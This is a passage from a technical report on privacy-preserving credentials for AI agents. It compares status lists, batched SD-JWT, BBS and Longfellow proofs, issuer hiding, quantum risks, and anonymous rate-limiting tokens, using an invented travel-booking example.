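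In reply, the Identity and Access Forum's *Statement from the Identity & Access Forum Steering Committee on mDL Privacy* (2025) complained that people were misrepresenting the standard and said that the forum's members also opposed surveillance. Andrew Hughes, who sits on the standards committee, said in the same webinar as Williams that an issuer would have to enable server retrieval deliberately and pay for it. In Biometric Update's *ISO’s mDL standard can’t guarantee issuer trustworthiness*, Christopher Goh of Austroads, the Australian and New Zealand roads body, said that the committee had wanted to make an existing practice safer. He said that companies were already building their own versions and would continue if the standard dropped it.

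*Thoughts on solving modern identity challenges* (2025), by MATTR, a company that sells credential software, says businesses ask issuers to confirm identities because plastic cards are easy to forge and websites can't examine them. It argues that this demand will persist even if it is ignored.

The ACLU overstated its case when it described digital licences as built to notify the government of every use. Server retrieval, the feature that would do this, is optional, and AAMVA's guidelines prohibit it. MATTR is right about the demand, but a digital signature already lets a verifier detect most forgeries without contacting the issuer. The signature's main limitation is that it can't show whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential since signing it.

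It is less clear whether a ban is enough. States promised never to switch the function on, but Timothy Ruff, who led the campaign, told StateScoop that this was "privacy by policy" and that policies change. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* adds that shared software libraries will probably include the whole standard, so a single decision could put the function into use. It recommends removing the function, since officials "cannot press a button they do not have". Removal seems right for agents too, especially since a new system has no old software to support.

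The critics have won at least part of what they wanted. Dock Labs' *Why The US Won't Allow "Phone Home" Digital IDs* (2025) reported that the standard's second edition would move server retrieval into a separate specification. That edition was still a draft in March 2026, according to a catalogue entry for the ISO standard. Germany's government faced similar questions about its EU wallet and said the project was committed to device retrieval, according to Biometric Update's *Nein telefon heim*.

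The campaign left it unclear whether checking a status list counts as phoning home. The Decentralized Identity Foundation counts any direct contact between a verifier and an issuer, even a revocation check. Manu Sporny, who works on web credential standards, wrote in an email quoted by Blockchain Commons that fetching a status list is nowhere near as serious. His distinction is reasonable if the list is long and the airline downloads it on a fixed schedule. If the airline fetches it only when an agent arrives, the issuer learns that one of its agents has just visited that airline.

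### Web Bot Auth and the platform's signature

Some agents already identify themselves without an issuer. In Web Bot Auth, the IETF's scheme for authenticating bots, a platform signs its agents' requests with its own key. Cloudflare says that it signs requests from its platform, as do OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The platform publishes its public keys at a web address, and its agent attaches that address and a signature to each request. The airline fetches the keys, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the keys for later requests. It can then recognise the platform whenever it returns, and limit or block its traffic.

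A valid signature proves only that somebody with one of the platform's keys signed the parts of the request it covers. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that a user authorised the request. In the invented booking, the airline would learn which platform hosts the agent. The travel company, its trust level and the user would stay hidden from the airline but not from the platform.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) warns that if the airline treats a whole platform as one visitor, blocking it over one bad agent may also block all its honest users. Giving each user a key and an address would fix this, but it would expose users in two ways.

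First, every website would see the same address, so sites could match their records with each other. Changing the key regularly wouldn't help, because Meunier and Major made the address the identifier so that sites could still recognise an agent after its key changes. Second, a website has to fetch the keys when an agent first visits. If a platform publishes one set of keys for everyone, the fetch reveals only that some agent visited the site. If each user has a separate set, whoever hosts it learns which new sites that user's agent is visiting.

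Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a person allows tracking, and suggest keys that represent a company or role instead. Their protocol excludes anonymous authentication, which Rescorla and Barnes try to supply, and has no revocation mechanism. A platform can remove a stolen key from its published set, but websites may accept the key until their copies of the set expire, which takes 24 hours with the draft's example settings.

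### An hour of exposure

The hypothetical issuer could limit the damage from a theft by issuing credentials that expire after one hour. It would then issue 960,000 credentials a day to 40,000 agents running around the clock, and would learn each time that a particular agent is active.

Alternatively, the issuer could issue 30-day credentials, the longest period AAMVA recommends before a digital licence needs refreshing, and publish a status list. A list of 131,072 bits takes up 16 KiB and has room for all 40,000 agents. An airline that downloads it every hour transfers 384 KiB a day. The issuer sees the download but can't tell which entry the airline checked.

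The table compares how long a thief could use a stolen credential and its key. It assumes that airlines refresh the status list every hour, that the issuer updates it at once, and that the thief didn't also obtain the separate key the agent uses for renewals. With that key, a thief could keep renewing the credential until somebody noticed.

| Design | If nobody notices the theft | After the issuer learns of it | What the issuer sees |
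|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour credentials | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour | When each agent is active |
| 30-day credentials, no list | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Monthly renewals |
| 30-day credentials with a list | Up to 30 days | Up to 1 hour | Monthly renewals and list downloads |
| Daily batches with a list | Up to 1 day | Up to 1 hour | One scheduled collection per agent per day, and list downloads |
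| 30-day credentials with a live check | Up to 30 days, unless the issuer spots it | Seconds | Every use |

Once the issuer knows about the theft, the status list works as quickly as one-hour credentials and reveals much less. One-hour credentials are much better against a theft that nobody notices. They also protect against careless relying parties, which might never download the list but can easily check an expiry date.

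Daily batches are probably the best compromise for the travel agents. If each agent gets 25 credentials a day, the issuer signs a million a day, slightly more than under the one-hour design, but each agent contacts it once a day instead of 24 times. The status list needs a million entries and grows to only about 122 KiB. The issuer must also decide what happens when an airline can't download a fresh list. If the airline refused every agent, an outage at the issuer would stop all sales. The airline could instead keep using the old list for searches but require a fresh one before issuing a ticket.

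### Should the issuer also be the monitor?

None of these designs helps the issuer notice a theft. South argues for a central identity provider that manages permissions and consent in one place, logs every authentication and can promptly revoke an agent's credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes an agent's behaviour part of its identity. Its design compares the agent's performance over time with the model declared at registration, because someone could register an honest agent and then secretly swap in a malicious model.

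The best argument for letting issuers monitor how their credentials are used is that it could help them detect stolen keys. Suppose a thief copies the travel agent's key and begins booking from another country. The travel company sees nothing unusual, because the thief's requests don't pass through its platform, and each airline sees one plausible customer. An issuer that was notified every time the credential was presented might notice within minutes that the agent was suddenly ten times as busy.

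A separate monitor could notice this too. Airlines and hotels would send it the agent's label and the time of each presentation, but nothing about the errand. If the monitor counted 300 presentations and the travel company had logged 22, someone else would have the key. The monitor would pass the label to the issuer, which would look up the credential and withdraw it.

This arrangement has two drawbacks. With daily batches, the monitor needs a table from the issuer that groups each agent's 25 credentials, and the issuer can't produce one if issuance is blind. The monitor also gets a record of when each agent was active. But it doesn't know who operates the agents, and the issuer doesn't know where they used their credentials.

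The other advantages of combining the jobs are smaller. Separating them hardly delays a shutdown, because a warning can pass from one organisation to another in seconds, while the airlines' copies of the status list may be an hour old. Victims benefit from having one body to call, and a shared complaints desk could fill that role, forwarding their reports without holding any records of use. Ramil and colleagues say that their behavioural check doesn't depend on the issuer, which suggests that somebody else could run it.

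Inside one company, splitting the issuing of credentials from the monitoring of their use would add cost but little privacy. South recommends a central provider particularly for such settings. For agents that use the public web, the separate monitor looks better, provided the two organisations have different owners and a contract that bars them from pooling data. A court might still order both to hand over their records.

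### Signs that an issuer sees use

An issuer's privacy policy is weak evidence of what it can observe. Website certificates have public logs that help outsiders catch misconduct by issuers, but Cloudflare notes that nothing equivalent exists for the visitor's side of the web. An auditor of the invented issuer would have to look for signs like these:

- **The check fails offline.** Let a test airline download the issuer's keys and a fresh status list, then cut its connection to the issuer. If it can no longer verify an agent, the system depends on live contact.
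- **Agents have their own keys or lists.** Enrol several test agents at the same trust level and compare their credentials. If the issuer uses a different signing key or status list address for each, it can recognise an agent from a download or a signature that should have looked like everyone else's.
- **Busy agents call more often.** Run one test agent hard and leave another idle. Both should contact the issuer at the same times. AAMVA requires licence apps to be able to log every contact with the issuing authority alongside every use, and a similar log would make this test easy.
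- **The issuer charges per check.** It can't send such an invoice without counting checks. Contracts that oblige websites to report each visit are an even clearer sign.
- **The software contains a dormant reporting function.** It doesn't matter that nobody has switched it on.
- **The issuer knows too much.** If it warns the travel company about unusual activity at a particular hotel, somebody has told it about the hotel.

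## Proving a trust level without revealing the rest

Daily batches stop the hypothetical issuer from tracking the travel agent across the web, but every credential in a batch still contains the agent's trust level, its region and the travel company's name. The airline only needs to know that the level is high enough, and several cryptographic methods can prove this without revealing anything else. Designers should define what the level means before choosing a method, because the proof is useful only if the level is meaningful.

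### What a trust level measures

An issuer might grade how thoroughly it checked the operator, how well the agent did in tests, or how the agent has behaved since.

| What the level grades | When the issuer gathers evidence | What makes the grade out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's identity and standing | At enrolment | The company changes hands or loses its insurance |
| The agent's test results | Before each release | A new model, a new tool or a new kind of attack |
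| The agent's conduct | All the time | Every further booking |

The issuer can inspect a company and test its agent without knowing about any trips. But to base a trust level on conduct, the issuer needs reports from airlines and hotels, which brings back the monitoring it was supposed to stay out of. A separate monitor could instead keep the score and send the issuer only the resulting grade. Some newer designs keep a running score inside the credential and update it without identifying the agent.

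In a lighter version, the issuer counts only complaints that prove justified, which it hears about anyway. But a count alone is unfair to busy agents, since three complaints in 50,000 bookings is a much better record than two in 40. The issuer can turn the count into a rate if the travel company reports its total bookings each month, without saying where they were. The company would have a motive to exaggerate the total, so somebody would need to check it against the company's accounts occasionally.

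A single trust level that combines all the evidence is hard to use, because "Level 3" could mean a well-known company with an untested agent or a well-tested agent from a company that nobody has visited. Ramil and colleagues' design has separate layers of evidence for the agent's model, its behaviour, its keys and the person who delegated authority to it. This suits relying parties because they have different concerns. An airline that holds seats without payment cares who the operator is, while a hotel that fears hijacked agents cares about the tests.

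An agent is easier to identify if it shows its separate grades on all three scales. With four grades on each scale, there are 64 combinations, so an average of 625 of the 40,000 agents share each one, and far fewer share the rare ones. The credential can hold all three grades as long as the agent shows each relying party only the grade that party needs.

Levels can also become outdated, for example if the issuer tests the travel agent in March and the company switches to a new model in April. The level should therefore apply only to the version the issuer tested and end when the company replaces that version. A new level can take effect the next morning if credentials are issued in daily batches, but with 30-day credentials the airline may see a month-old level unless the issuer revokes the old credential.

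Promotions can also let services link an agent's records. If an airline and a hotel each see a returning agent's level rise on a day when the issuer promoted only one agent, they can tell it is the same agent. Changing many agents' levels on the same date would be safer.

Someone also has to decide what qualifies for each level. Issuers that charge operators for certificates have a reason to be generous, while relying parties have a reason to demand the top level because they would lose only a few customers by doing so. Each airline that demands level 4 when level 3 is enough pushes agents into the smallest group and shuts out newer companies. It seems better for a body that doesn't sell certificates to define the levels, and for relying parties to publish which level they require and why.

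### Salted hashes

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, describes the simplest method, usually called SD-JWT. It became an IETF Proposed Standard in November 2025. SD-JWT uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short number from which nobody can feasibly recover the text.

1. For each statement, the issuer picks a random number called a salt, at least 128 bits long, and computes h = SHA-256(salt, name, value).
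2. The issuer shuffles the hashes, puts them in a document with the agent's public key, and signs the document. The agent receives the document and all the salts.
3. To prove its level, the agent sends the airline the signed document and one opened statement: (salt, "trust level", 4). It also signs the airline's random number with its private key.
4. The airline checks both signatures, hashes the opened statement and looks for the result in the document.

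The salt matters because there are only four trust levels. Without it, the airline could hash "trust level" with each of the four values and see which hash appeared in the document, even if the agent had withheld its level.

This method can also prove "level 3 or higher" if the issuer gives every agent three yes-or-no statements: at least level 2, at least level 3 and at least level 4. The travel agent reveals only the statement about level 3. Every credential should contain all three statements, whether the answer to each is yes or no, because a credential with fewer hashes would stand out. When a statement applies only to some holders, Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoy hashes to the other holders' credentials.

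The repeated signature is again the weakness, because it lets two sites match their records even if the agent revealed no statements. One-time credentials from a batch can prevent this, but each needs new salts as well as a new key, and Fett and colleagues also require the issuer to round or randomise any dates and times. If all 25 credentials in a batch carried the same issue time to the second, sites could match them by that time alone.

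Batches can't stop the issuer from recognising its own signature when a site passes it on. Fett and colleagues note that an issuer may be able to compel this, for instance if a government issues the credentials and orders sites to report them. The EU's wallets currently use salted hashes with batches, and Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, concludes that they therefore fail the unlinkability requirement in the EU's own regulation. (The English text at first required "unlikeability", which a correction fixed in April 2025.)

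### BBS signatures

A BBS signature, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, lets the agent make a fresh proof for every visit from a single credential. The signature covers a list of values m₁ to mₙ, such as the trust level, the region and the company's name. In the steps below, capital letters are points on an elliptic curve and small letters are numbers. Anyone can multiply a point by a number, but no known method lets an ordinary computer feasibly recover the number from the result.

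1. The issuer, whose private key is x, computes B = P + m₁·H₁ + … + mₙ·Hₙ, where P and the Hs are public points. It picks a random number e and computes A = B/(x + e). The signature is the pair (A, e).
2. For each visit, the agent picks a new random number r and computes A′ = r·A and B′ = r·B − e·A′.
3. The agent sends A′ and B′ to the airline. If the signature is genuine, B′ equals x·A′, and the airline can check this with the issuer's public key without learning x.
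4. The agent adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows numbers r, e and m₁ to mₙ that produce B′, and that any values it has chosen to reveal are among them.

Because r changes, A′ and B′ look like new random points on each visit. The airline and the hotel can't match them, and neither can the issuer, even if both companies hand over their records.

*BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) describes a credential format that builds on this and adds range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits. The agent first sends a commitment, C = m·G + s·H, which fixes its level m without revealing it. Here s is a new random number, and G and H are public points. The agent then proves that m is the level the issuer signed and that l ≤ m < u. To prove "level 3 or higher" in a system with four levels, l is 3 and u is 5.

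To check that the agent's trust level m is 3 or 4, the airline subtracts 3·G from C, leaving a commitment to m − 3. This hidden number is 0 for an agent at level 3 and 1 for an agent at level 4. The agent proves that the number equals its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1, without revealing which it is. An agent at level 2 would have −1, whose square is 1, so it can't produce the proof. For wider ranges, the agent splits the number into binary digits and proves that each digit equals its own square.

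Four trust levels hardly justify range proofs, because the yes-or-no statements would work in a BBS credential too. Range proofs are more useful when the issuer can't predict the threshold. An airline might want to know that somebody has tested the agent within the last 90 days, or that the credential hasn't expired. Bormann's format requires the issuer to keep the expiry date out of the part of the credential that everyone sees. If 30-day credentials showed their expiry dates and the issuer spread renewals evenly over the month, the dates would divide the 400 top-level agents into groups of about 13.

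The format is still at an early stage. Bormann hasn't yet specified how to encode a range proof, or chosen a method for tying a credential to a key in a phone's security chip. Celi (2026) explains in *ECDSA-PoP* that these chips generally support only ECDSA, an ordinary signature method, on one particular curve, and that this was a key reason the first EU wallets use one-time batches instead. Celi's draft proposes a proof that connects an ECDSA key in the chip to a BBS credential.

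The obstacle is smaller for the travel agent because it runs on a platform's servers. Lehmann says issuers' server hardware is easier to change than phone chips and can support several signature methods. The same should be true of a platform's server hardware. Someone who runs an agent on their own phone would still face the problem.

### General proofs over ordinary signatures

Longfellow, designed by Google's Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, uses a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof to show that an ordinary ECDSA signature is valid without revealing it. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), they say that schemes like BBS have been hard to deploy partly because issuers would have to change their existing systems. Issuers can support Longfellow without changing anything, but the agent has to do the extra work of generating the proof.

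1. Developers turn the airline's checks into a circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications. Its public inputs x include the issuer's public key, the required level, today's date and the airline's random number. Its private inputs w are the credential and the signatures. The circuit C gives C(x, w) = 0 only if the issuer's signature is valid, the credential hasn't expired, the level is at least 3 and the agent's own key signed the random number.
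2. The agent runs the circuit and then a protocol called sumcheck, in which a prover answers a short series of random questions to show that it did a long calculation correctly. The agent derives the questions from a hash function, so the airline doesn't need to take part.
3. The agent hides the transcript of questions and answers in a commitment and sends the commitment to the airline.
4. Using a second proof system, Ligero, the agent proves that the hidden transcript would convince anyone who checked it.

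The last step works on the transcript, which is much shorter than the circuit, so the method is fast enough to use. Proving "level 3 or higher" needs no special technique, because a circuit can compare two numbers. But someone has to write and check a separate circuit for each credential format.

### Size, speed and standards in 2026

| | SD-JWT in batches | BBS | Longfellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two sites match their records? | Not if the agent uses each credential at one site | No | No |
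| Can the issuer recognise a presentation that a site shares? | Yes | No | No |
| Size of the proof | No separate proof | About 1 kB | About 300 kB |
| Time to produce it | One ordinary signature | About 10 ms | About 400 ms |
| What the issuer must change | Hash each statement and sign batches | Adopt a new signature method | Nothing |
| Status | Proposed Standard since November 2025 | Research group draft | Informational draft, July 2026 |

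Lehmann's size and time estimates for BBS and Longfellow are rough, but the gap is wide enough to matter. The invented booking's 22 presentations would take about 22 kB and a fifth of a second of computing with BBS, compared with 6.6 MB and nearly nine seconds with Longfellow. Longfellow's figures are acceptable for one trip, but if each of the 40,000 agents made such a booking daily, relying parties would receive 264 GB of proofs a day.

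With either method, the issuer could sign 40,000 credentials a month, one per agent, instead of the million a day that batches of 25 require.

An airline that certifies agents for its own website could use even smaller proofs. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) studies systems in which the issuer and the relying party are the same. In a version of BBS for such systems, a presentation that hides five values takes 384 bytes. This approach wouldn't work for the hypothetical issuer, because 20 airlines would need its secret key to check credentials, and anyone with that key can also create them.

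Longfellow has been getting faster. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving possession of a single ECDSA signature takes 16.7 ms on a recent Mac, which it describes as close to BBS. That figure excludes hashing the credential and finding the right statements inside the hidden document, which take up most of the time in a full presentation.

Researchers disagree about which method is simpler. Lehmann calls general proofs over ECDSA very complex and expects this to make them hard to secure, standardise and certify. Frigo and colleagues count about 2,300 lines of code for Longfellow's two main components, compared with 11,299 for a library that implements the type of curve BBS uses. Their count understates Longfellow's complexity because it excludes the circuits, and a mistake in a circuit could let someone prove a false level. But Longfellow has had more scrutiny than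 most new cryptography. A second organisation has written a compatible implementation, and Frigo and colleagues have had parts of the design formalised for machine checking.

Neither BBS nor Longfellow has the standing of SD-JWT. The IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, was on revision 10 of its BBS draft in 2026 and intends to publish it only as an informational document. *Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026), which specifies the Longfellow proof system, is also a draft intended only as an informational document. EU officials plan to include Longfellow as an experimental feature in their age verification system, which would be a useful test at scale.

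A designer who has to launch now should probably choose SD-JWT credentials issued in daily batches, with yes-or-no statements for each trust level. The main reason to wait for BBS or Longfellow is a threat that batches can't address, such as an issuer that can order websites to hand over what they received.

### How many levels a system can afford

Even a perfect proof reveals that the statement it proves is true. If the statement is true of n out of N agents, the proof reveals log₂(N/n) bits of information about the agent, and each bit halves the number of agents it could be. Singling out one agent among 40,000 takes 15.3 bits.

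| What the agent proves | Agents left | Bits revealed | Agents left if it also shows its region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid credential | 40,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Level 2 or higher | 16,000 | 1.3 | 320 |
| Level 3 or higher | 4,000 | 3.3 | 80 |
| Exactly level 3 | 3,600 | 3.5 | 72 |
| Level 4 | 400 | 6.6 | 8 |

For the travel agent, proving "level 3 or higher" instead of its exact level makes the group ten times as large. The region reveals another 5.6 bits. Every region has the same mix of levels, so the 6.6 bits from the level and the 5.6 from the region add up to 12.3 (after rounding). That leaves 3 of the original 15.3 bits, or eight agents.

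Averages hide this problem. If every agent showed its exact level, the average disclosure would be only 1.3 bits, because most agents are at level 1 and reveal very little. The agents at the top reveal five times as much. The average would be accurate for the system as a whole, but an issuer that advertised it would mislead the 400 top-level operators, who had worked hardest for their certificates.

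Relying parties can also narrow down an agent's trust level by asking about two thresholds. If an airline asks for proof of at least level 3 and then of at least level 4, an agent that proves the first and declines the second is almost certainly at level 3. An agent should therefore respond to only one fixed threshold at each site, and the site should have to publish that threshold.

A designer can use this arithmetic to limit the number of levels. Let k be the smallest group the designer will accept, and let a be the number of equal groups into which the rest of the presentation divides the agents, so a is 50 if they show their regions and 1 if they show nothing else. When agents reveal their exact levels, each level needs at least k·a agents. When they prove only that they meet a threshold, there need to be at least k·a agents in total at or above the highest threshold that anyone may demand.

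Levels usually thin out towards the top. If a fraction f of the agents at or above each level also reach the next one, then N·f^(L−1) agents reach level L, and the number of levels must satisfy:

L ≤ 1 + log(N/(k·a)) / log(1/f)

Suppose the designer wants groups of at least 100 and a quarter of the agents pass each step. With 40,000 agents and no region shown, the limit is 5.3, so the system can have five levels. If the agents show their regions, the limit drops to 2.5, so it can have only two. The invented issuer's steps are less regular, but it is also limited to two levels when the region is visible, because the table shows 320 agents at "level 2 or higher" and only 80 at "level 3 or higher".

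The formula also shows how much revealing other details reduces the number of possible trust levels. Doubling the number of agents allows only half a level more, while revealing the region removes nearly three. A designer who wants more levels should start by removing other details.

The mathematics doesn't determine what k should be. Counting every certified agent is also unsafe, because many never visit a particular airline. If only a tenth of the top-level agents search that airline's flights on a given day, the real group there is 40. The designer should use the number of agents active at a typical relying party, which a busy issuer could publish without identifying anyone.

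### The issuer's name is also a disclosure

In all the methods described so far, the airline learns which issuer signed the credential, because it needs that issuer's public key. In an example from Fett and colleagues, a drug rehabilitation centre issues a vaccination certificate, and anyone who checks it can guess that its holder may have a substance use disorder, even if the holder hides every statement in it.

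Agents could have the same problem. Suppose the airline also accepts a small issuer, run by patients' associations, which has certified 30 agents to the top level's standard. An agent that names this issuer must be one of those 30, and its user is probably ill. If the airline learned only that one of the two issuers had certified it, the agent could be any of 430.

The simplest remedy is for several issuers to use a common name, as Fett and colleagues suggest. With ordinary signatures they would also have to share a private key, so one careless issuer could expose the key for all of them. Cryptographers have developed an alternative called issuer hiding, and Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann (2026) describe credentials of this kind that reveal only that the issuer belongs to a trusted set, which they call the policy. In one approach, the airline signs the public key of each issuer it trusts.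 The agent then proves that it holds both a credential and the airline's signature on the key of the credential's issuer, without showing either.

In *Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials*, Katz and Sefranek (2025) offer a version of issuer hiding for BBS that they say could fit into existing standards. They have since joined Flamini, Friedrichs, Lehmann and a sixth researcher on *Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials*, which they revised in October 2026. None of this work is ready for an ordinary developer to install.

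Hiding the issuer weakens accountability. Rescorla and Barnes counted on sites to reject every bot from a lax issuer, which a site can't do if it can't tell issuers apart. If bots from the group cause trouble, the site must either drop issuers from its list one at a time to see whether the trouble stops, or tolerate the laxest issuer. The issuers also need to define "level 3" the same way, which is another reason for someone other than the issuers to define the levels.

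The airline chooses the set of issuers, so it could defeat issuer hiding by listing only one, or by giving different agents different lists. The agent should refuse to answer unless the list is public and long enough. Issuer hiding seems worthwhile when an issuer's name reveals something about the user, as the names of the patients' associations would. Naming a general issuer with 40,000 agents reveals little and gives the airline a way to hold the issuer responsible.

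### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer could work out an issuer's private key from its public key if the issuer uses ECDSA or BBS. Both depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which is the problem of recovering a number from a point multiplied by that number. An attacker with the key could issue top-level credentials to anyone.

Old BBS presentations would still be safe from exposure. The agent sent A′ = r·A with a random r, and for any other agent's signature, some r would have produced the same A′. Even unlimited computing power therefore can't identify the agent. The commitment C = m·G + s·H hides the trust level in the same way, since every possible level fits some value of s. Orrù calls this statistical anonymity and lists it for a version of BBS whose protection against forgery does depend on discrete logarithms.

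In some designs, anonymity as well as unforgeability depends on a problem that a quantum computer could solve. Orrù's comparison includes one such scheme, developed for the messaging app Signal. Someone could store presentations from such a system today and identify the holders years later. Forgery becomes a danger only once an attacker has a quantum computer, so an issuer can prepare by changing its signatures before then, but no later change can protect presentations that someone has already stored. A designer should therefore check the two guarantees separately.

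With SD-JWT, the undisclosed statements would probably stay hidden, because hashes and long random salts protect them. The signature would be as easy to forge as any other ECDSA signature.

Longfellow, often described as quantum-safe, is still vulnerable to an attacker who can break ECDSA. Its proof system relies only on the hash function SHA-256, but the agent uses it to prove that it holds a valid ECDSA signature, so the attacker could forge the credential and then produce a correct proof about it. To prevent this, the issuer would have to switch to a quantum-resistant signature, such as ML-DSA. Frigo and colleagues tested this and needed 858 ms to prove possession of one ML-DSA signature, about 50 times as long as for ECDSA. The 22 presentations in the invented booking would take about 19 seconds of computing, which a travel agent on a server could manage.

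Frigo and colleagues argue that deploying new elliptic-curve cryptography in 2026 "is not responsible", which would rule out BBS. They are promoting a rival system, but recent news makes their argument harder to dismiss. In December 2026, The Record reported on unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. US officials urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Without the details, a designer can't tell whether the discoveries affect the signatures on credentials.

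The warnings make forgery a more pressing concern, but they don't weaken the anonymity of BBS presentations, which doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard. BBS could still be reasonable for credentials that last a day and protect against spam or small losses, if the issuer has a replacement ready. For a system that will take years to build, Longfellow's approach looks safer because the issuer can change the signature without replacing the whole proof system. Relying parties will probably be the slowest to switch, so their software should support a second signature method from the start.

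## Limiting abuse without naming the agent

Unlinkable proofs prevent the airline from tracking each agent's requests, which is an ordinary defence against abuse. If 1,000 searches arrive in a minute, each with a valid proof of "level 3 or higher", the airline can't tell whether 1,000 agents searched once or one agent searched 1,000 times. Slowing everyone down would punish honest agents too. The airline needs a way to count each agent's requests, and to reduce an agent's access after bad conduct, without recognising the agent when it returns.

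### Tokens that work once

The simplest method is Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol that originally spared users of the Tor anonymity network from solving repeated CAPTCHAs. It uses blind issuance, so the issuer can't recognise the tokens it has signed.

1. The agent logs in to its platform, which allows it a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour.
2. For each token, the agent picks a random 32-byte string k, called a nullifier. The issuer signs k blindly, and the agent recovers an ordinary signature σ.
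3. The agent sends k and σ to the airline with its request. The airline checks the signature and searches its record of spent tokens. If k is already there, it refuses the request.

A nullifier shows that a token has been reused without identifying the holder. The platform has a reason to enforce the hourly limit because an issuer can stop trusting a platform that lets its users get too many tokens.

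Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes three limits of this approach, the first of which is the traffic it adds. With the common RSA version, each token takes 256 bytes in each direction, so 1,000 requests need half a megabyte for the tokens alone.

The second is that an agent can't safely spend the same token at two sites. Suppose each of the 22 sites in the invented booking allows 100 requests an hour. An agent needs 2,200 tokens to use its full allowance everywhere, but a hostile agent could spend all of them at one airline. If agents could reuse the same 100 tokens at every site, each site's limit would hold, but any two sites that saw the same k could match their records.

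The third limit is the lack of revocation, since nobody can cancel one agent's unspent tokens.

### One credential, many uses

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) solve the first two problems. The issuer gives the agent one credential, from which the agent can make up to N single-use tokens for each site.

1. The agent picks a secret number m. Without seeing m, the issuer returns a message authentication code (MAC) on it. A MAC is like a signature, except that checking it requires the issuer's secret key.
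2. For each request, the agent picks a number i from 0 to N − 1 that it hasn't yet used at this site. It computes a tag T = G/(m + i), where G is a point on an elliptic curve that anyone can derive from the site's name.
3. The agent sends i, T and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed T from the number covered by a valid MAC.
4. The airline checks the proof and rejects the request if it has seen T before.

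If N is 100, an agent can make only 100 different tags for one airline. The hotel has a different G, so the same m and i produce a different tag there, and the two companies can't match them. If a site derives G from the current hour as well as its name, the allowance renews every hour. The agent should pick i at random, because counting upwards would reveal how many requests it had already made.

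The agent can also send many requests at once, which is useful when it searches 20 airlines. But a future quantum computer could recover m from stored tags and link all of the agent's visits.

ARC still doesn't allow revocation. Cloudflare suggests pairing each presentation of the credential with a Privacy Pass token that the site replaces after a good request and withholds after a bad one. But the agent must then wait for one site's answer before contacting the next, and losing the token locks it out of every site that accepts the credential. The site also has to decide whether to replace the token after a single request, although an attack may become visible only over many requests.

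### A hidden balance

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site adjust an agent's access gradually by controlling a credit balance that the site cannot see. With a visible counter in the credential, an airline could check that the counter was above zero, reduce it and sign a new credential. But the airline could also give one agent an unusual balance, such as 8,413 credits, and recognise that agent when it returned with that number.

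1. The agent holds a credential that covers a nullifier k and a balance c. The site knows neither.
2. To make a request that costs s credits, the agent reveals k. It also sends a commitment to a new nullifier and to the remaining balance, c − s, with a proof that both balances are consistent and that c − s isn't negative.
3. The site checks that k is new and decides how many credits, t, to give back. A commitment to a balance b has the form b·G + r·H, so the site can add t·G to turn it into a commitment to b + t without learning b.
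4. The site issues a credential for the new balance, which the agent uses for its next request.

The site can therefore deduct more from the balance of an agent that behaves badly than from one that behaves well. If the site returns no credential, the agent is shut out. The proof that the balance isn't negative works on binary digits, as a range proof for a trust level does, which makes ACT's messages fairly long.

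An agent can't use ACT for several requests at once, because each request needs the credential returned by the previous one. Cloudflare proposes combining ACT with ARC. An ARC credential with N set to 1 admits the agent once to each site, and the site then issues its own ACT credential. The agent can deal with 20 airlines in parallel, and each airline can separately reduce or end the agent's access.

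Both methods require the issuer's secret key to check a credential. An airline that issues its own ACT credentials has that key, but a single ARC credential is meant to work at many sites. Cloudflare could check ARC credentials for the websites behind its network, but the hypothetical issuer can't share its key with 20 airlines. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

### What the methods cost

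In October 2025, Cloudflare published measurements of all these methods. The table compares what it takes to give an agent 1,000 uses. VOPRF tokens are a lighter kind of Privacy Pass token and, like ARC and ACT, can only be checked with the issuer's key. The RSA figures for issuing are the measurement for one token multiplied by 1,000.

| | RSA tokens | VOPRF tokens, in a batch | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
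| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 2,690 ms | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Data exchanged to issue them | 512 kB | 64 kB | 0.7 kB | 0.3 kB |
| Server time to check one use | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data the agent sends per use | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |

Issuance takes about 70 times as much server time with VOPRF tokens as with ARC, but ARC's advantage shrinks with every request because an ARC presentation takes 13 times as long to check as a VOPRF token. An agent that makes all 1,000 requests uses about 156 ms of server time with VOPRF tokens and 741 ms with ARC. The two totals are equal at around 143 requests. Most agents probably use a small part of their allowance at any one site, so ARC could still use less server time overall.

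None of these overheads would be a problem for an airline. One processor core could check more than 500 ACT presentations a second, at 1.79 ms each. The choice should depend on how the site's operator wants to deal with misconduct.

### Anchors and moderators

A rate limit is useless if an agent can get a new credential whenever it reaches the limit. Mozilla points out that the limit has to depend on something scarce, and that many things would work, including a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. A VPN company, for example, could vouch for each of its subscribers, so websites would no longer have to treat everyone using the VPN as one suspicious visitor.

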